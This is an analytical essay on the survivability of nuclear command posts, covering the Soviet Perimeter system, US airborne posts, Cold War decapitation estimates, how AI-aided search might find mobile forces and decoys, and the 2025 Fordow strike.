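In Blair's 1993 account, the bunker crew only carried out certain mechanical procedures and the rest was automatic. Daily Kos (2009), an American political blog, gives the crew a larger part. Three or four duty officers sat in a concrete globe deep underground with a checklist:

- Had the leadership switched the system on?
- Had they lost all communication with the Kremlin and the military commanders?
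- Was there seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes?

If the answer to all three was yes, the officers had authority to launch the command rockets. In this account, the Soviets had also drawn up plans for a fully automatic version, called Dead Hand, but decided it was too risky. Many writers now use that name for the system the Soviets built.

Accounts also differ on whether the crews at the missile silos had to act. According to Blair, the signal could fire the missiles without them. The National Interest's *Dead Hand* instead describes the command rockets as authorising whoever was in the silos to launch.

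Some of this disagreement may be about wording, since an officer who must press a button when three conditions are met could be described as making a decision or as carrying out a procedure. The important question is whether he could refuse if he suspected a mistake. The account in which the crew decides seems more likely, because it explains why the Soviets put officers in the bunker at all. But a crew ordered to follow a checklist and unable to contact anyone might not have been much of a safeguard.

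### Fewer leaders to save, more ways to go wrong

Perimeter meant that Soviet leaders no longer had to survive for their country to retaliate. They only had to switch the system on before they died. Suppose, for illustration, that the leaders have a 30 percent chance of surviving an attack and getting an order out. If they fail, an activated Perimeter has a 60 percent chance of doing it for them. The chance that the forces receive an order is then

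1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 72 percent.

If there is only a 50 percent chance that the leaders activated the system in time, the figure falls to 51 percent. In a surprise attack with no preceding crisis, it might be no better than the original 30 percent.

Two Russians familiar with the system, Valery Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, said in a Wired article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* that it was also meant to restrain the Soviets themselves. A leader who received an uncertain warning could activate Perimeter and wait, knowing that the Soviets would still retaliate if the warning proved true and he was killed. Zheleznyakov said the aim was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". This purpose did not require the Americans to know about Perimeter, so it would help explain why the Soviets kept it secret, which made little sense if they wanted it to deter an attack.

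It is less clear whether Perimeter made Soviet leaders more willing to wait before launching. Blair (2014) points out that the Soviets also adopted launch on warning, the policy of firing before the enemy's warheads arrive. Leaders might therefore have chosen to fire early even if Perimeter allowed them to wait.

Perimeter also created a new way to start a nuclear war by mistake. Requiring both explosions and lost communications reduces this risk, as long as a single event is unlikely to produce both. If the chance of a false explosion reading during a crisis is 1 in 1,000 and the chance of an innocent communications failure is 1 in 100, the chance of both happening independently is 1 in 100,000. But a single nuclear accident near Moscow could set off the sensors and cut the lines. If the chance of such an accident is 1 in 2,000, it is 50 times as likely as the two independent failures together.

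A small nuclear attack could have the same effect. Perimeter could launch everything it could reach while the General Staff was alive but out of contact, and perhaps wanted to limit the war. The general aboard Looking Glass took command on almost the same two conditions, but he could not attack without an order. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch by Perimeter was impossible to estimate but clearly rose in a crisis, when the Soviets would have switched it on.

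### Why the two countries chose differently

American submarines could not get as close to Moscow as Soviet submarines could to Washington, because Moscow is about 400 miles from the nearest sea and Washington is little more than 100 miles from the open Atlantic. But from late 1983 the United States stationed Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which Soviet leaders feared could reach Moscow within about ten minutes. The Urals, some 900 miles east of Moscow, offered more distance, but leaders could not get there on short notice.

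A shelter outside the city is useful only if there is time to reach it. CIA analysts wrote that the Soviets expected a period of tension, and probably conventional fighting, before any nuclear war. The analysts thought most of the leadership would survive a large American attack if it had as little as a few hours' warning. The alert rates Lippold reports fit the Soviet expectation of a period of tension before war. The Soviets kept no long-range bombers on alert, while the United States usually kept about 30 percent of its bombers ready. Soviet satellites could give about 30 minutes' warning of an American ICBM launch, but they did not watch every missile field continuously.

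Soviet officers later disagreed about how well they could have used any warning. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) interviewed many of them for the Pentagon in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. General Gelii Batenin said that the Soviets listened to the hourly test signal on the West's nuclear release network and believed they would recognise a real launch order. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff, thought that deciding to strike first would have taken so long that the Soviet Union could only have retaliated. Hines and colleagues caution that some officers were uncomfortable with the questions and tape recorders, and that they themselves wrote up some interviews from notes or memory.

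A story in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) makes Akhromeev's doubts easier to understand. During a 1972 exercise, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of his citizens. A general who was there recalled that Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a button and asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise.

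Funding also mattered. Spread over the programme's roughly 25 years, the CIA's estimate for the relocation sites comes to between $1.1 billion and $2.2 billion a year at American prices, excluding staff, communications and shelters inside the cities. Soviet planners did not have to persuade an independent legislature, whereas McNamara could not get a House committee to fund construction of even one deep shelter.

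The Soviet and American systems differed most over delegation. Blair writes that giving generals advance authority to launch was "anathema" in a Soviet political culture built on central control. American presidents did give some commanders such authority, which he regards as the American version of Perimeter, with less machinery and more people able to give the order. Perimeter kept that power from Soviet generals by having the leadership make most of the decision beforehand, which left no chance to fit the response to the attack.

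The CIA thought that the commanders of the Soviet Union's 16 military districts could probably manage civil administration, recovery and support for the armed forces on their own if they lost contact with Moscow. This assessment did not refer to launching strategic missiles.

### The 1989 net assessment

Lippold's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School compared how well the two command systems could support a nuclear war lasting weeks or months.

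| | United States | Soviet Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed posts | Four main posts, only two of them hardened; SAC's headquarters could withstand less than 20 psi | Many hardened bunkers, including deep shelters for the top leaders |
| Command aircraft | More capable, but few in number and dependent on ground support | Of doubtful quality |
| Warning | Better satellites | Less capable satellites, partly offset by duplication |
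| Communications | More advanced, but with electronics sensitive to electromagnetic pulse | Many alternative links, buried cables and some older equipment that resists the pulse better |
| Control | No adequate plan for restoring contact between surviving leaders and forces | Rigidly centralised, with little room for local initiative |

He concluded that the United States was well prepared for the start of a nuclear war, but that its ability to keep fighting beyond a few hours or days was questionable. He thought the Soviets could probably continue to function after a determined attack on their command system.

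He recommended more command aircraft, a number of mobile ground posts and several new hardened sites, because he expected later strikes to destroy some of them. He did not favour either bunkers or mobility. He also wanted prearranged procedures for presidential successors to contact one another and establish who was in charge.

The Soviet half of the comparison is weaker. It relies heavily on *Soviet Military Power*, published by the Pentagon, which had every reason to make the threat look large, and it does not account for Perimeter, which Blair described publicly only in 1993. Lippold himself quotes John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution, who was more sceptical and thought the Soviets' heavy investment in protection showed "awareness of exposure rather than confidence in secure protection".

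Later evidence supports Steinbruner. Burr notes that interviews with former Soviet officials revealed deep worry about an American first strike on their command system, similar to the worry in Washington about a Soviet strike. The Soviets had far more bunkers than the Americans but still built Perimeter in case everyone in them was killed or cut off.

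## When mobility beat hardening in the Cold War cases

The table compares the main kinds of command post that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union built or planned. The times are for leaders who start from their usual offices.

| Post | How it would survive | What the attacker had to know | Time to reach safety | Staff and data | Endurance | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
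| Raven Rock | Hardening | Its location, which was no secret | About 30 minutes | Up to 3,000 people, with computers | 30 days | Accurate missiles |
| Deep Underground Command Center (never built) | Depth | Its location | 10 to 15 minutes | 50 or 300 people | 30 days | Antennas at the surface |
| Looking Glass | Continuous flight | Its position or orbit | None: the general was aboard | About ten people with paper records | At most 72 to 96 hours per aircraft | It needed an order from someone else |
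| NEACP | Takeoff on warning | Its airfield, then its position | About 18 minutes | 15 staff at first, more on the 747 | At most 72 to 96 hours (EC-135) | The president's trip to the aircraft |
| Command ships | Movement at sea | Their current position | 30 to 60 minutes | About 300 staff | At least two weeks | Slow and easy to follow |
| Alaska's command train | Leaving its base in a crisis | Its stretch of track | It had to leave before an attack | 20 to 40 people | More than 30 days | Unreliable radios |
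| Truck posts (proposed in 1981) | Random, covert movement | The position of every truck | None for crews already on the road | Small | Weeks, with hidden supplies | A limited range of tasks |
| PYTHON groups | Dispersal and secrecy | Every site | They had to leave before an attack | 80 to 150 people each | About 30 days | Survivors had to find one another |
| Soviet deep shelters | Depth and concealment | 8 to 16 sites for the top leaders | A few hours' warning | Large | Not publicly known | Little use in a surprise attack |

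The posts with the most staff were fixed or slow, and Looking Glass, which was probably the hardest to hit, carried about ten people. So no post was best at everything, but the cases do support a rule about when mobility was the better choice. A mobile post was more likely than a hardened one to survive and do its job if:

- the attacker knew where the fixed post was and had accurate warheads;
- the mobile post was already moving, or had enough warning to escape;
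- the attacker could not track it;
- the country needed it only briefly.

### Accurate warheads and a known target

The next table shows how many missiles an attacker would need for at least a 90 percent chance of destroying three posts. It uses the same assumptions as the earlier estimates: 8-megaton warheads, missiles that are 70 percent reliable, and an aircraft that fails at 3 psi. In flight, the aircraft flies a known orbit with a radius of 30 nautical miles.

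| Post | CEP 2 nautical miles | CEP 1 | CEP 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raven Rock, hardened to 400 psi | 39 | 11 | 2 |
| Aircraft in a known orbit | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Aircraft on its runway | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The mountain command post was nearly as hard to destroy as the aircraft in flight, and far safer than the parked aircraft, when missiles typically missed by two miles. When the typical miss was a quarter of a mile, the mountain post was no safer than the parked aircraft.

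The Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980) dates the search for alternatives to fixed missile silos to the mid-1960s, when planners already foresaw that fixed targets would eventually become vulnerable. By 1981, Hamre and colleagues thought that virtually any fixed site on the ground had little chance of surviving a direct attack.

Two cases limit this condition. If the deep shelter under Washington really could have survived a direct hit, accuracy would have mattered much less against it. The PYTHON sites were fixed and mostly soft, but the Soviets could not aim at them without knowing where they were, so the sites did not need to move as long as their locations stayed secret.

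### Already moving

Looking Glass is the clearest success because it needed no warning. NEACP used the same type of aircraft but is the clearest failure, because it would probably have been on the runway when submarine-launched missiles arrived.

In 1979 a software test caused screens at NORAD, SAC, the Pentagon and Fort Ritchie to show a full-scale Soviet missile attack. According to *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (Hayes, 2018), a lecture that draws on Scott Sagan's research into nuclear accidents, the alert ended after six minutes. A missile from a nearby submarine might have arrived in about the same time. The president's command aircraft took off only after officers had declared the alarm false. The crew may have been waiting for confirmation, so the incident is weak evidence of how fast they could have left. It does suggest that ground alert depended on people acting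 before they were sure an attack was under way.

In a crisis, the National Emergency Airborne Command Post (NEACP) aircraft could have left their bases before an attack. Carter (1985), in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, presumed that some of the fleet would take off when tension rose. The ships, trains and trucks could have benefited from their mobility only if they too had left their bases before an attack.

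### Hard to track

Moving did not conceal the command ships, since a trawler could follow them. Trains were somewhat harder to track, although railway dispatchers had to know where they were.

The evidence on aircraft is mixed. Carter wrote that the Soviets could not target a command aircraft once it was airborne. WSEG had been less confident in 1972, when it warned about barrages and about enemy aircraft homing on radio signals. The two views are compatible if Carter meant that the Soviets could not aim a missile at the aircraft itself, because a barrage requires a great many warheads but not that kind of aim.

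Carter also expected that new technology might one day let the Soviets track the aircraft and steer missiles towards it in flight. If those missiles could reliably get within lethal range, the 60 in the table would fall to two.

### Needed only briefly

This condition applies mainly to aircraft. A ship or train could operate for weeks, but an aircraft has to land, and after an attack it might have nowhere to land. Carter also described hazards in the air that the barrage calculations leave out, including radioactive clouds, turbulence from thousands of fireballs, and dust that could damage the engines.

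A post can accept all this if it only has to send a go code, but not if it has to direct a long war. Hamre and colleagues found that money spent on managing an attack as it happened did little to help a post last for weeks. Managing an attack required elaborate equipment and a large staff, and the 747 could carry 45 people, compared with 20 on the EC-135. Lasting for weeks required small, simple units that could hide. Hamre and colleagues also doubted that the 747's longer endurance was worth much if the EC-135s it worked with could not keep flying.

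Looking Glass fully met the first two conditions and partly met the other two. But all four concern only the vehicle, and the American plans most often failed at getting a president aboard.

### The 1972 estimate

According to estimates in a study of the network that would carry the order to fire, less than one percent of Soviet strategic forces could cut off 80 percent of American ones. Eberhardt Rechtin, the Pentagon's telecommunications chief, sent the results to Defense Secretary Melvin Laird early in 1972, in a summary that Wainstein and colleagues quote. If the United States spent about $4 billion over five to ten years, it would take 10 percent of Soviet forces to cut off 50 percent of American ones.

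For a hypothetical Soviet force of 2,000 warheads, the attack would grow from fewer than 20 warheads to 200. Each one percent of Soviet forces would cut off an average of 5 percent of American forces instead of at least 80 percent. That is a large return on $4 billion, given that the Pentagon was already spending $2 billion to $4 billion a year on all command, control and telecommunications. But half the American force would still be cut off. Rechtin called the improved figures "better, but hardly comforting". He expected others to recheck the study and thought the results were very unlikely to turn out well.

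Laird wrote at the bottom that he did not think the Joint Chiefs were as aware of the problem as they should be, and that he would have to convince them, then SAC, then Congress.

Looking Glass, which met most of the conditions for mobility, was in the air throughout this period, and the estimate was still 80 percent. A surviving post could do little without the relays and radio links that connected it to the forces. The published figures do not separate the loss of posts from the loss of links, so it is unclear from them how much a better mobile post would have helped.

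Burr quotes a 1971 WSEG report that found that a small part of the Soviet arsenal could disable the worldwide command system. The Joint Staff concluded that year that a "fully survivable, perfect" system was not attainable, and recommended dedicated satellites, a larger airborne post and better low-frequency radios on aircraft.

### The academic debate of the 1980s

Most of this argument was secret until about 1980. Over the next few years, several analysts made it public and agreed that command was easier to destroy than the weapons.

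In one of the best-known estimates, John Steinbruner (1986) wrote in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems* that either superpower could disable the other's command system with 1 to 5 percent of its arsenal, and he thought 1 percent was probably enough. Such an attack would destroy the organisations that managed the other side's weapons, even though many of the weapons would survive.

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, concluded in *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) that the system's vulnerability ruled out effective retaliation and invited the Soviets to strike first. Decades later, he wrote that the secret decapitation studies declassified since then had all found that a small number of weapons would be enough.

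Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, concluded that some of the command system would survive an attack and that surviving forces would retaliate massively, if late. His estimates appear in a chapter of *Managing Nuclear Operations* (Carter, Steinbruner and Zraket, eds., 1987). According to Hayes, Carter counted 143 top-priority national command sites, 587 of second priority, and 1,577 smaller posts, communications sites and alternate airfields. At two warheads each, the first group would take 286 warheads and the whole list 4,614, so an attack meant to stun the command system would itself have to be massive.

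The warhead estimates differ partly because they count different things. Hamre and colleagues listed 39 key installations, which would take 78 warheads at two each. Grier, reviewing Blair's book, gave perhaps 250. Steinbruner's range is 100 to 500 for an arsenal of 10,000, and Carter's 286 for the top-priority sites falls near the middle of it. The sources differ more about what would happen after such an attack. Blair thought the forces might never retaliate effectively, while Carter thought they would retaliate without much central direction. If Carter was right, an attacker could not count on escaping retaliation, and neither side could be sure of controlling the war.

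In 1981 the Australian strategist Desmond Ball argued that the prospects of controlling a nuclear war once it had begun were dismal. His *Controlling Theatre Nuclear War* (1989) described a continuing debate over whether command systems would limit escalation or contribute to it.

Carter illustrated the difficulty with a chain of eight steps in a limited nuclear war. One side attacks, the other correctly understands the attack and sends out a measured response, and the first side understands that response and stops. If each step has a 90 percent chance of going as planned, the chance that all eight do is

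0.9^8 ≈ 43 percent.

Carter chose the 90 percent figure arbitrarily, but the example is useful for judging command posts. Even if a perfect mobile post made one step, sending the American order, certain to succeed, the other seven steps at 90 percent each would reduce the overall chance of success to 48 percent.

Carter had the most faith in mobile posts. He considered the airborne posts and relays critical to all the nuclear forces, and he thought it was worth spending more on survivable posts and communications. Blair wanted quick repairs to ensure prompt retaliation, followed by a system that would let the country wait at least 24 hours before retaliating. An EC-135 could fly for only 20 hours without refuelling, so Blair's long-term goal required tankers, surviving airfields or posts on the ground.

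Steinbruner put less trust in equipment of any kind. In peacetime, he argued, the armed forces concentrate on preventing unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In a crisis they also have to make sure authorised orders get through, and no one at the top can fully control how thousands of people make that change. He thought governments should put more effort into preventing crises than into planning how to manage them. His argument applies to mobile posts too, because a post that can take over when its superiors are silent might do so by mistake.

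### Evidence without a nuclear attack

No enemy ever attacked any of these posts with nuclear weapons. The record consists of calculations, exercises and the choices that governments made.

The calculations are most reliable for the simplest questions, such as whether a soft aircraft survives a nearby explosion on its runway, and much less reliable for predicting whether a whole network would work. The secretary of the Air Force admitted to the secretary of defense that command and control "does not readily lend itself to quantifiable cost-effectiveness analysis" and offered a mainly qualitative comparison.

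Exercises could show delays but not the effects of explosions. In the worldwide High Heels exercise of 1967, staff were slow to process requests to release selected nuclear weapons, and commanders were slow to reformat decisions and pass them on. Communications also failed in a real emergency that year, when an order for the intelligence ship *Liberty* to leave the area of the Arab-Israeli war was delayed, sent the wrong way around the world, and delivered to the wrong addressees. Israeli forces attacked the ship. The order did not go through the nuclear command system, but the failure occurred even though every station was intact.

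Governments' choices are even weaker evidence, because money and rivalry between services affected them. SAC turned to an all-airborne system after McNamara stopped work on its bunker, so the decision does not show that SAC thought aircraft were better at every job. If American officials exaggerated Soviet capabilities, as Burr thinks possible, hardened posts were safer than the estimates suggest, but so were aircraft waiting on the ground.

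### Mixing fixed and mobile posts

Since each kind of post had a different weakness, it made sense to have several kinds. *Command, Control, and Communications (C3)*, a chapter of a 1981 study of the MX missile by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, applies this principle to radio. No link can be made certain to survive, so the forces should have several that fail in different ways. High-altitude explosions could black out high-frequency radio for hours, for example, but very-high-frequency signals might bounce off the disturbed layer of air and travel farther than usual.

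A mixture of posts would also have complicated the timing of an attack. If the Soviets had launched submarine missiles and ICBMs at the same moment, the submarine missiles might have destroyed the aircraft on the ground but left Raven Rock standing for another 10 to 20 minutes, long enough to send a go code. If they had delayed the submarine missiles so that everything landed together, the ICBM launch would have given the aircraft time to take off. This advantage was fragile, because a single submarine missile could have cut Raven Rock's outside communications.

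The objection to mixing is that several weak posts add little if the same attack disables them all. Suppose an attack has a probability q of destroying any one post, independently of the others, and there are n posts. Suppose also that there is a probability c of some common failure that stops every post from working. The chance that at least one still works is

(1 − c)(1 − q^n).

If each post has a 60 percent chance of being lost (q) and there is no risk of a common failure that disables them all, three posts give a 78 percent chance that at least one still works. If the chance of a common failure (c) is 30 percent, that figure falls to 55 percent. Doubling the number of posts to six raises it to 67 percent, and no number of posts can raise it above 70 percent. Halving c to 15 percent gives three posts the same 67 percent chance.

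Electromagnetic pulse was the most obvious threat that mobile and fixed command posts shared. Carter wrote that the pulse from a single nuclear explosion several hundred kilometres up could cover the whole country, and it would reach bunkers, trucks and aircraft in flight. Hamre and colleagues estimated that protecting 27 EC-135s against it would cost $65 million, while two more 747 command posts would cost about $600 million. Experts disagreed about how much damage the pulse would do, but at those prices it made sense to protect the existing aircraft before buying more.

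Losing the president, or all the radio relays, would also have been a common failure, because bombers, land-based missiles and submarines, though very different, depended on the same orders. A 1981 Joint Chiefs study, which Burr summarises, found that if an early strike damaged the command system, all three forces would have a low chance of reliably carrying out a launch under attack.

The case for combining fixed and mobile posts is strongest when they differ in location, communications and who can give orders, as well as in how they survive. WSEG found in 1960 that four hardened centres were little more likely to survive than one. A bunker, an aircraft already in the air and a few hidden trucks would have been a better combination, provided each had its own links to the forces and someone authorised to give orders through them.

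Hamre and colleagues estimated that improving both the initial response and endurance would add $3.9 billion to command spending over ten years, less than 3 percent of what the country was likely to spend on strategic forces in the first five years. But they also noted that the Pentagon had been combining functions in fewer installations to save money in peacetime, so the loss of any one could disable a major part of the system.

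## Whether moving targets can still hide from modern search

The case for mobile command posts assumes that an attacker can destroy any target it can locate but cannot locate a moving post in time. During the Cold War, this assumption was roughly true for aircraft in flight but often false for ships. Satellites, drones and machine learning have since made searching much easier. Most recent studies of this problem focus on missile trucks and submarines, which carry retaliatory weapons, but an attacker could use the same methods to look for a command post.

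### Lieber and Press

The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press started much of the current debate. They argue that states have protected their nuclear forces by hardening them, concealing them and keeping many of them. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (Belfer Center, 2017), a summary of their longer journal article, they write that accurate warheads have greatly reduced the value of hardening and that better sensors are making forces harder to conceal. Arsenals have also shrunk since the Cold War.

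By their figures, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017. An attacker would have needed 25 of the 1985 warheads to have a 90 percent chance of destroying one silo. By the kill formula in the first section, the ratio of lethal radius to CEP must have grown about fivefold.

In practice, the attacker could not have sent 25 warheads in quick succession, because one that exploded nearby without destroying the silo might have destroyed or deflected the next. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, explains that accuracy removes this problem too. If warheads fail only by malfunctioning, the attacker can assign several to each target. Two warheads that are each 90 percent reliable have a 99 percent chance of destroying a bunker as hard as a silo. Accurate warheads can also have lower yields and explode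 high enough to avoid most fallout, which might make a first strike more tempting.

Lieber and Press's argument is much stronger against bunkers than against mobile targets, because the evidence on concealment is weaker. They contrast the 1991 Gulf War, when the coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, with the radar satellites, drones and ground sensors available since. They also mapped how much of North Korea's road network such sensors could cover. Ludvik points out that, by their own admission, the result does not carry over to countries as large as Russia or China, and that their evidence on submarines comes from the Cold War. Even according to the Belfer Center summary, finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge".

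### How long a random search takes

Suppose a command post is somewhere in an area A, and a searcher travelling at speed v detects everything within a strip of width W. In time t it sweeps an area of Wvt. If it wanders at random, it sometimes covers the same ground twice, and the chance that the post remains unfound is

exp(−Wvt/A).

The average time to find the post is A/(Wv). For example, a drone that sweeps a strip 10 km wide (W) at 200 km/h (v) covers 2,000 square kilometres an hour. If the post could be anywhere in a million square kilometres (A), about the area of Egypt, the drone would take 500 hours on average to find it. A hundred drones would take 5 hours.

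| Search | Average time to find one post | Chance of finding it within 30 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 drone, 1,000,000 km² | 500 hours | 0.1% |
| 100 drones, 1,000,000 km² | 5 hours | 10% |
| 100 drones, 100,000 km² | 30 minutes | 63% |
| 1,000 drones, 100,000 km² | 3 minutes | Over 99.9% |

Finding every post takes longer than finding one. With 100 drones searching the full area, the attacker needs about 15 hours for a 95 percent chance of finding a single post and about 26 hours for the same chance of finding all ten.

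AI could widen the strip (W) by picking fainter signs out of noisy data, and shrink the area (A) by learning where crews usually go. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that AI could plausibly reduce the area an attacker had to search or bomb by orders of magnitude. As the table shows, a tenfold reduction would help an attacker as much as having ten times as many drones.

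The formula underestimates an organised search, which wastes less effort. A hundred drones flying parallel strips would find a stationary post within 5 hours at most. But the formula makes searching look easier than it is in other ways, because it treats detection within the strip as certain and ignores false alarms, hills, and crews that hear a drone and drive into a tunnel. It also assumes that the drones survive. A hundred of them crossing a nuclear-armed country for hours before an attack would give its leaders plenty of warning.

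### Detecting a truck and tracking it

The formula also covers only the time up to detection. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* describes mobile launchers as easy to destroy if their current position is known accurately, but extremely hard to find and track for long enough to strike. A truck that moves for 30 minutes after its last sighting can be 40 km away.

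Suppose a satellite network checks on the truck every three minutes and has a 95 percent chance of finding it again each time. After 30 minutes, or ten checks, the chance of an unbroken track is 60 percent. For ten trucks, the chance that all the tracks are unbroken is less than 1 percent. If a track breaks, the search can resume in a small area, but by then the missile may already be on its way to the wrong place.

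In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, MacDonald simulated the use of space-based radar to track missile trucks and plan attacks on them. He found that such a system would need 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. Cheap or already available countermeasures could defeat it, so he thought it unlikely to threaten mobile missiles seriously.

Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. By August 2025, according to Breaking Defense, the US Space Force had already launched satellites that could support a joint project with the National Reconnaissance Office, the American spy satellite agency, to track targets on land and at sea. SpaceNews' *Pentagon budget affirms Space Force role tracking moving targets from orbit* lists mobile missile launchers among the targets and says the network will use many satellites in low orbit. MacDonald's point about countermeasures still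 applies because it does not depend on the price of satellites.

Several of the countermeasures Lalwani described are very simple. Crews can hang netting over roads, build decoys, hide under bridges, and move in short bursts at night or under cloud. Radar works through cloud and darkness, so these conditions mainly defeat cameras, but a tunnel or a steep valley can block both radar and cameras. Radar that detects motion also loses track of a truck when it parks. The searcher then has to find a stationary vehicle in an image, possibly under a net. In a war, the hiding side could also attack the satellites, though Lalwani called this provocative.

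### Aircraft

The earth's curvature has so far helped protect command aircraft by limiting how far away ground radar can detect them. Satellites do not have that limit. In 2025 the Space Force was still working out what was feasible, and TWZ's *Tracking Moving Aircraft Via Radar Satellites Instead Of Surveillance Jets* called the idea far from reality. The service has since awarded SpaceX $4.16 billion for satellites to track and target aircraft anywhere in the world, according to Space Systems Command's *U.S. Space Force Accelerates Fielding Space Based Airborne Target Indicator Program*. The contract does not guarantee a working network, and these satellites would threaten Russian and Chinese command aircraft rather than American ones, though other countries may eventually build similar systems.

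Tracking a free-flying Looking Glass would not be enough to destroy it, since the barrage estimate already assumed that the attacker knew its position at launch. In 1985 Ashton Carter foresaw the larger danger, missiles that receive the aircraft's new positions in flight and steer towards it.

A command aircraft derived from an airliner also normally flies among thousands of similar planes, but it would lose that cover if authorities grounded civilian traffic during a crisis.

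### Submarines

Analysts have long worried that new sensors might make the oceans "transparent". Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined technologies including quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. He found that only the use of AI to process passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's noise, would improve detection. He expects the gains to be gradual and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

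Submarines are hard to find mainly because radar barely penetrates seawater and a modern submarine makes little noise compared with the ocean around it. Winter-Levy mentioned that nuclear submarines sometimes collide because neither crew has detected the other. The area to search is also enormous. Suppose an underwater drone sweeps a strip 10 km wide, a generous assumption for a quiet submarine, at 10 km/h. An attacker would need 100,000 such drones to find a submarine in 50 million square kilometres of ocean in an average of 5 hours.

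Submarines have been easier to find in the past. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at following Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. According to Lieber and Press, the Americans at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. The Soviets probably did not know how exposed their submarines were, and a navy today might not know this about its own.

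A forecast covering decades also depends on how fast research moves. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the US Navy's first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that the class is meant to serve until late in the century. If AI greatly speeds up science, a rival could develop a new way of finding submarines faster than the Navy could redesign them. The physical obstacles would remain, as LawAI argues, because better analysis cannot recover a sound that never reaches the sensor. A new kind of sensor could change that, but Sanchez found no good candidate.

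### Deceiving the searcher

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, thinks AI may help the hider more than the searcher. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) wrote in *Military Deception* that technologies of misdirection already seemed to be winning. Geist develops the argument in his 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*.

Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, explains Geist's two reasons for doubting that more sensors will reveal everything. First, some of the data will be wrong because of faulty equipment or enemy deception. The searcher needs a theory to decide which reports to ignore, and the data alone cannot supply one. Second, the computing gets harder as data accumulate. A program has to find the arrangement of forces that best fits all the reports, and in the worst case the work grows faster than anyone can add computers.

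The point about computing is weaker than the point about bad data, which could ruin even a simple search. Lin acknowledges that the worst case may never arise in practice and that an approximate answer may be good enough. An attacker looking for ten command posts does not need a perfect picture of the country.

If ten command trucks are hidden among 100,000 similar vehicles, a classifier that detects 99 percent of the real ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others produces about 10 correct detections and 1,000 false alarms. If engineers reduce the false alarm rate to 0.01 percent, the classifier flags about 20 vehicles, and about half are real. If the defender then deploys 100 decoys that fool the classifier, it flags about 120 vehicles, and only about 8 percent are real. The attacker then has to strike all of them or find another way to tell them apart.

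Geist calls systems for this kind of deception "fog-of-war machines". They could include objects shaped to trick image classifiers, forged radio signals and fake pictures. Their designers have an advantage because a country can test its decoys against its own sensors and knows how its own trucks behave, while an attacker cannot rehearse against the defender's actual forces. But a defender who misjudges the enemy's sensors may rely on decoys that don't work.

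In October 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, the US Air Force chief of staff, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. That period has ended, and the Space Force is still buying satellites for this purpose.

Fear of being found can matter even if the search fails. *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (Defense One, 2018) describes a RAND study's warning that even a modest improvement in tracking missiles might make a country feel less secure and make a crisis more dangerous.

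### How a command post differs from a missile

Several differences affect how far these findings apply to command posts. An attacker trying to disarm a country has to find nearly all its weapons, since a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. There are far fewer command posts, so an imperfect search for them is more useful.

A mobile command post is easier to hide than a missile launcher because it can travel in a plain van. Launchers are huge and distinctive, and Winter-Levy pointed out that China drives its launchers through Beijing in public parades, so anyone can get pictures for training a classifier.

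The van loses much of that advantage when it transmits, as a command post eventually must. If each transmission gave the enemy a 2 percent chance of locating it, five messages, enough to pass on a go code, would bring the total risk to about 10 percent. Directing a war could easily take a hundred messages, which would raise the risk to 87 percent. Short bursts, remote antennas and civilian networks would lower the risk per message.

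An attacker might also disable a command post by cyberattack without finding it, and moving the post would not protect its software. Winter-Levy considered cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command systems, and also the hardest to assess. Attackers cannot safely test their malware on the real network, and defenders will use AI too.

### What happened at Fordow

On 22 June 2025 the United States bombed Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain, along with two other nuclear sites. The Council on Foreign Relations counts 125 aircraft in the operation, including B-2 bombers carrying 30,000-pound bombs designed to penetrate the ground. Satellite images described by Fortune (2025) showed new craters, holes on the ridge and possibly collapsed tunnel entrances, but no visible damage to the underground halls.

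Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told its board that he expected "very significant damage" to the centrifuges, the sensitive machines that enrich uranium. He added that nobody could yet fully assess the damage underground, UN News (2025) reported. Within days he said the centrifuges were no longer operational, according to Ynetnews' *IAEA chief*. He told a French broadcaster that "annihilated" was too strong a word, according to The Hill's *UN watchdog* (2025).

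Estimates of the effect on Iran's whole nuclear programme differed more. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated it, while *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) reported early assessments of a delay of only months. The plant could have stopped working while the programme kept some of what it needed to recover.

Iran also said it had moved its enriched uranium to an undisclosed location, which inspectors could not verify. Israel had started bombing on 13 June, so Iran had nine days' notice that its nuclear sites were in danger. If the claim was true, moving the uranium saved it from an attack that the building could not escape.

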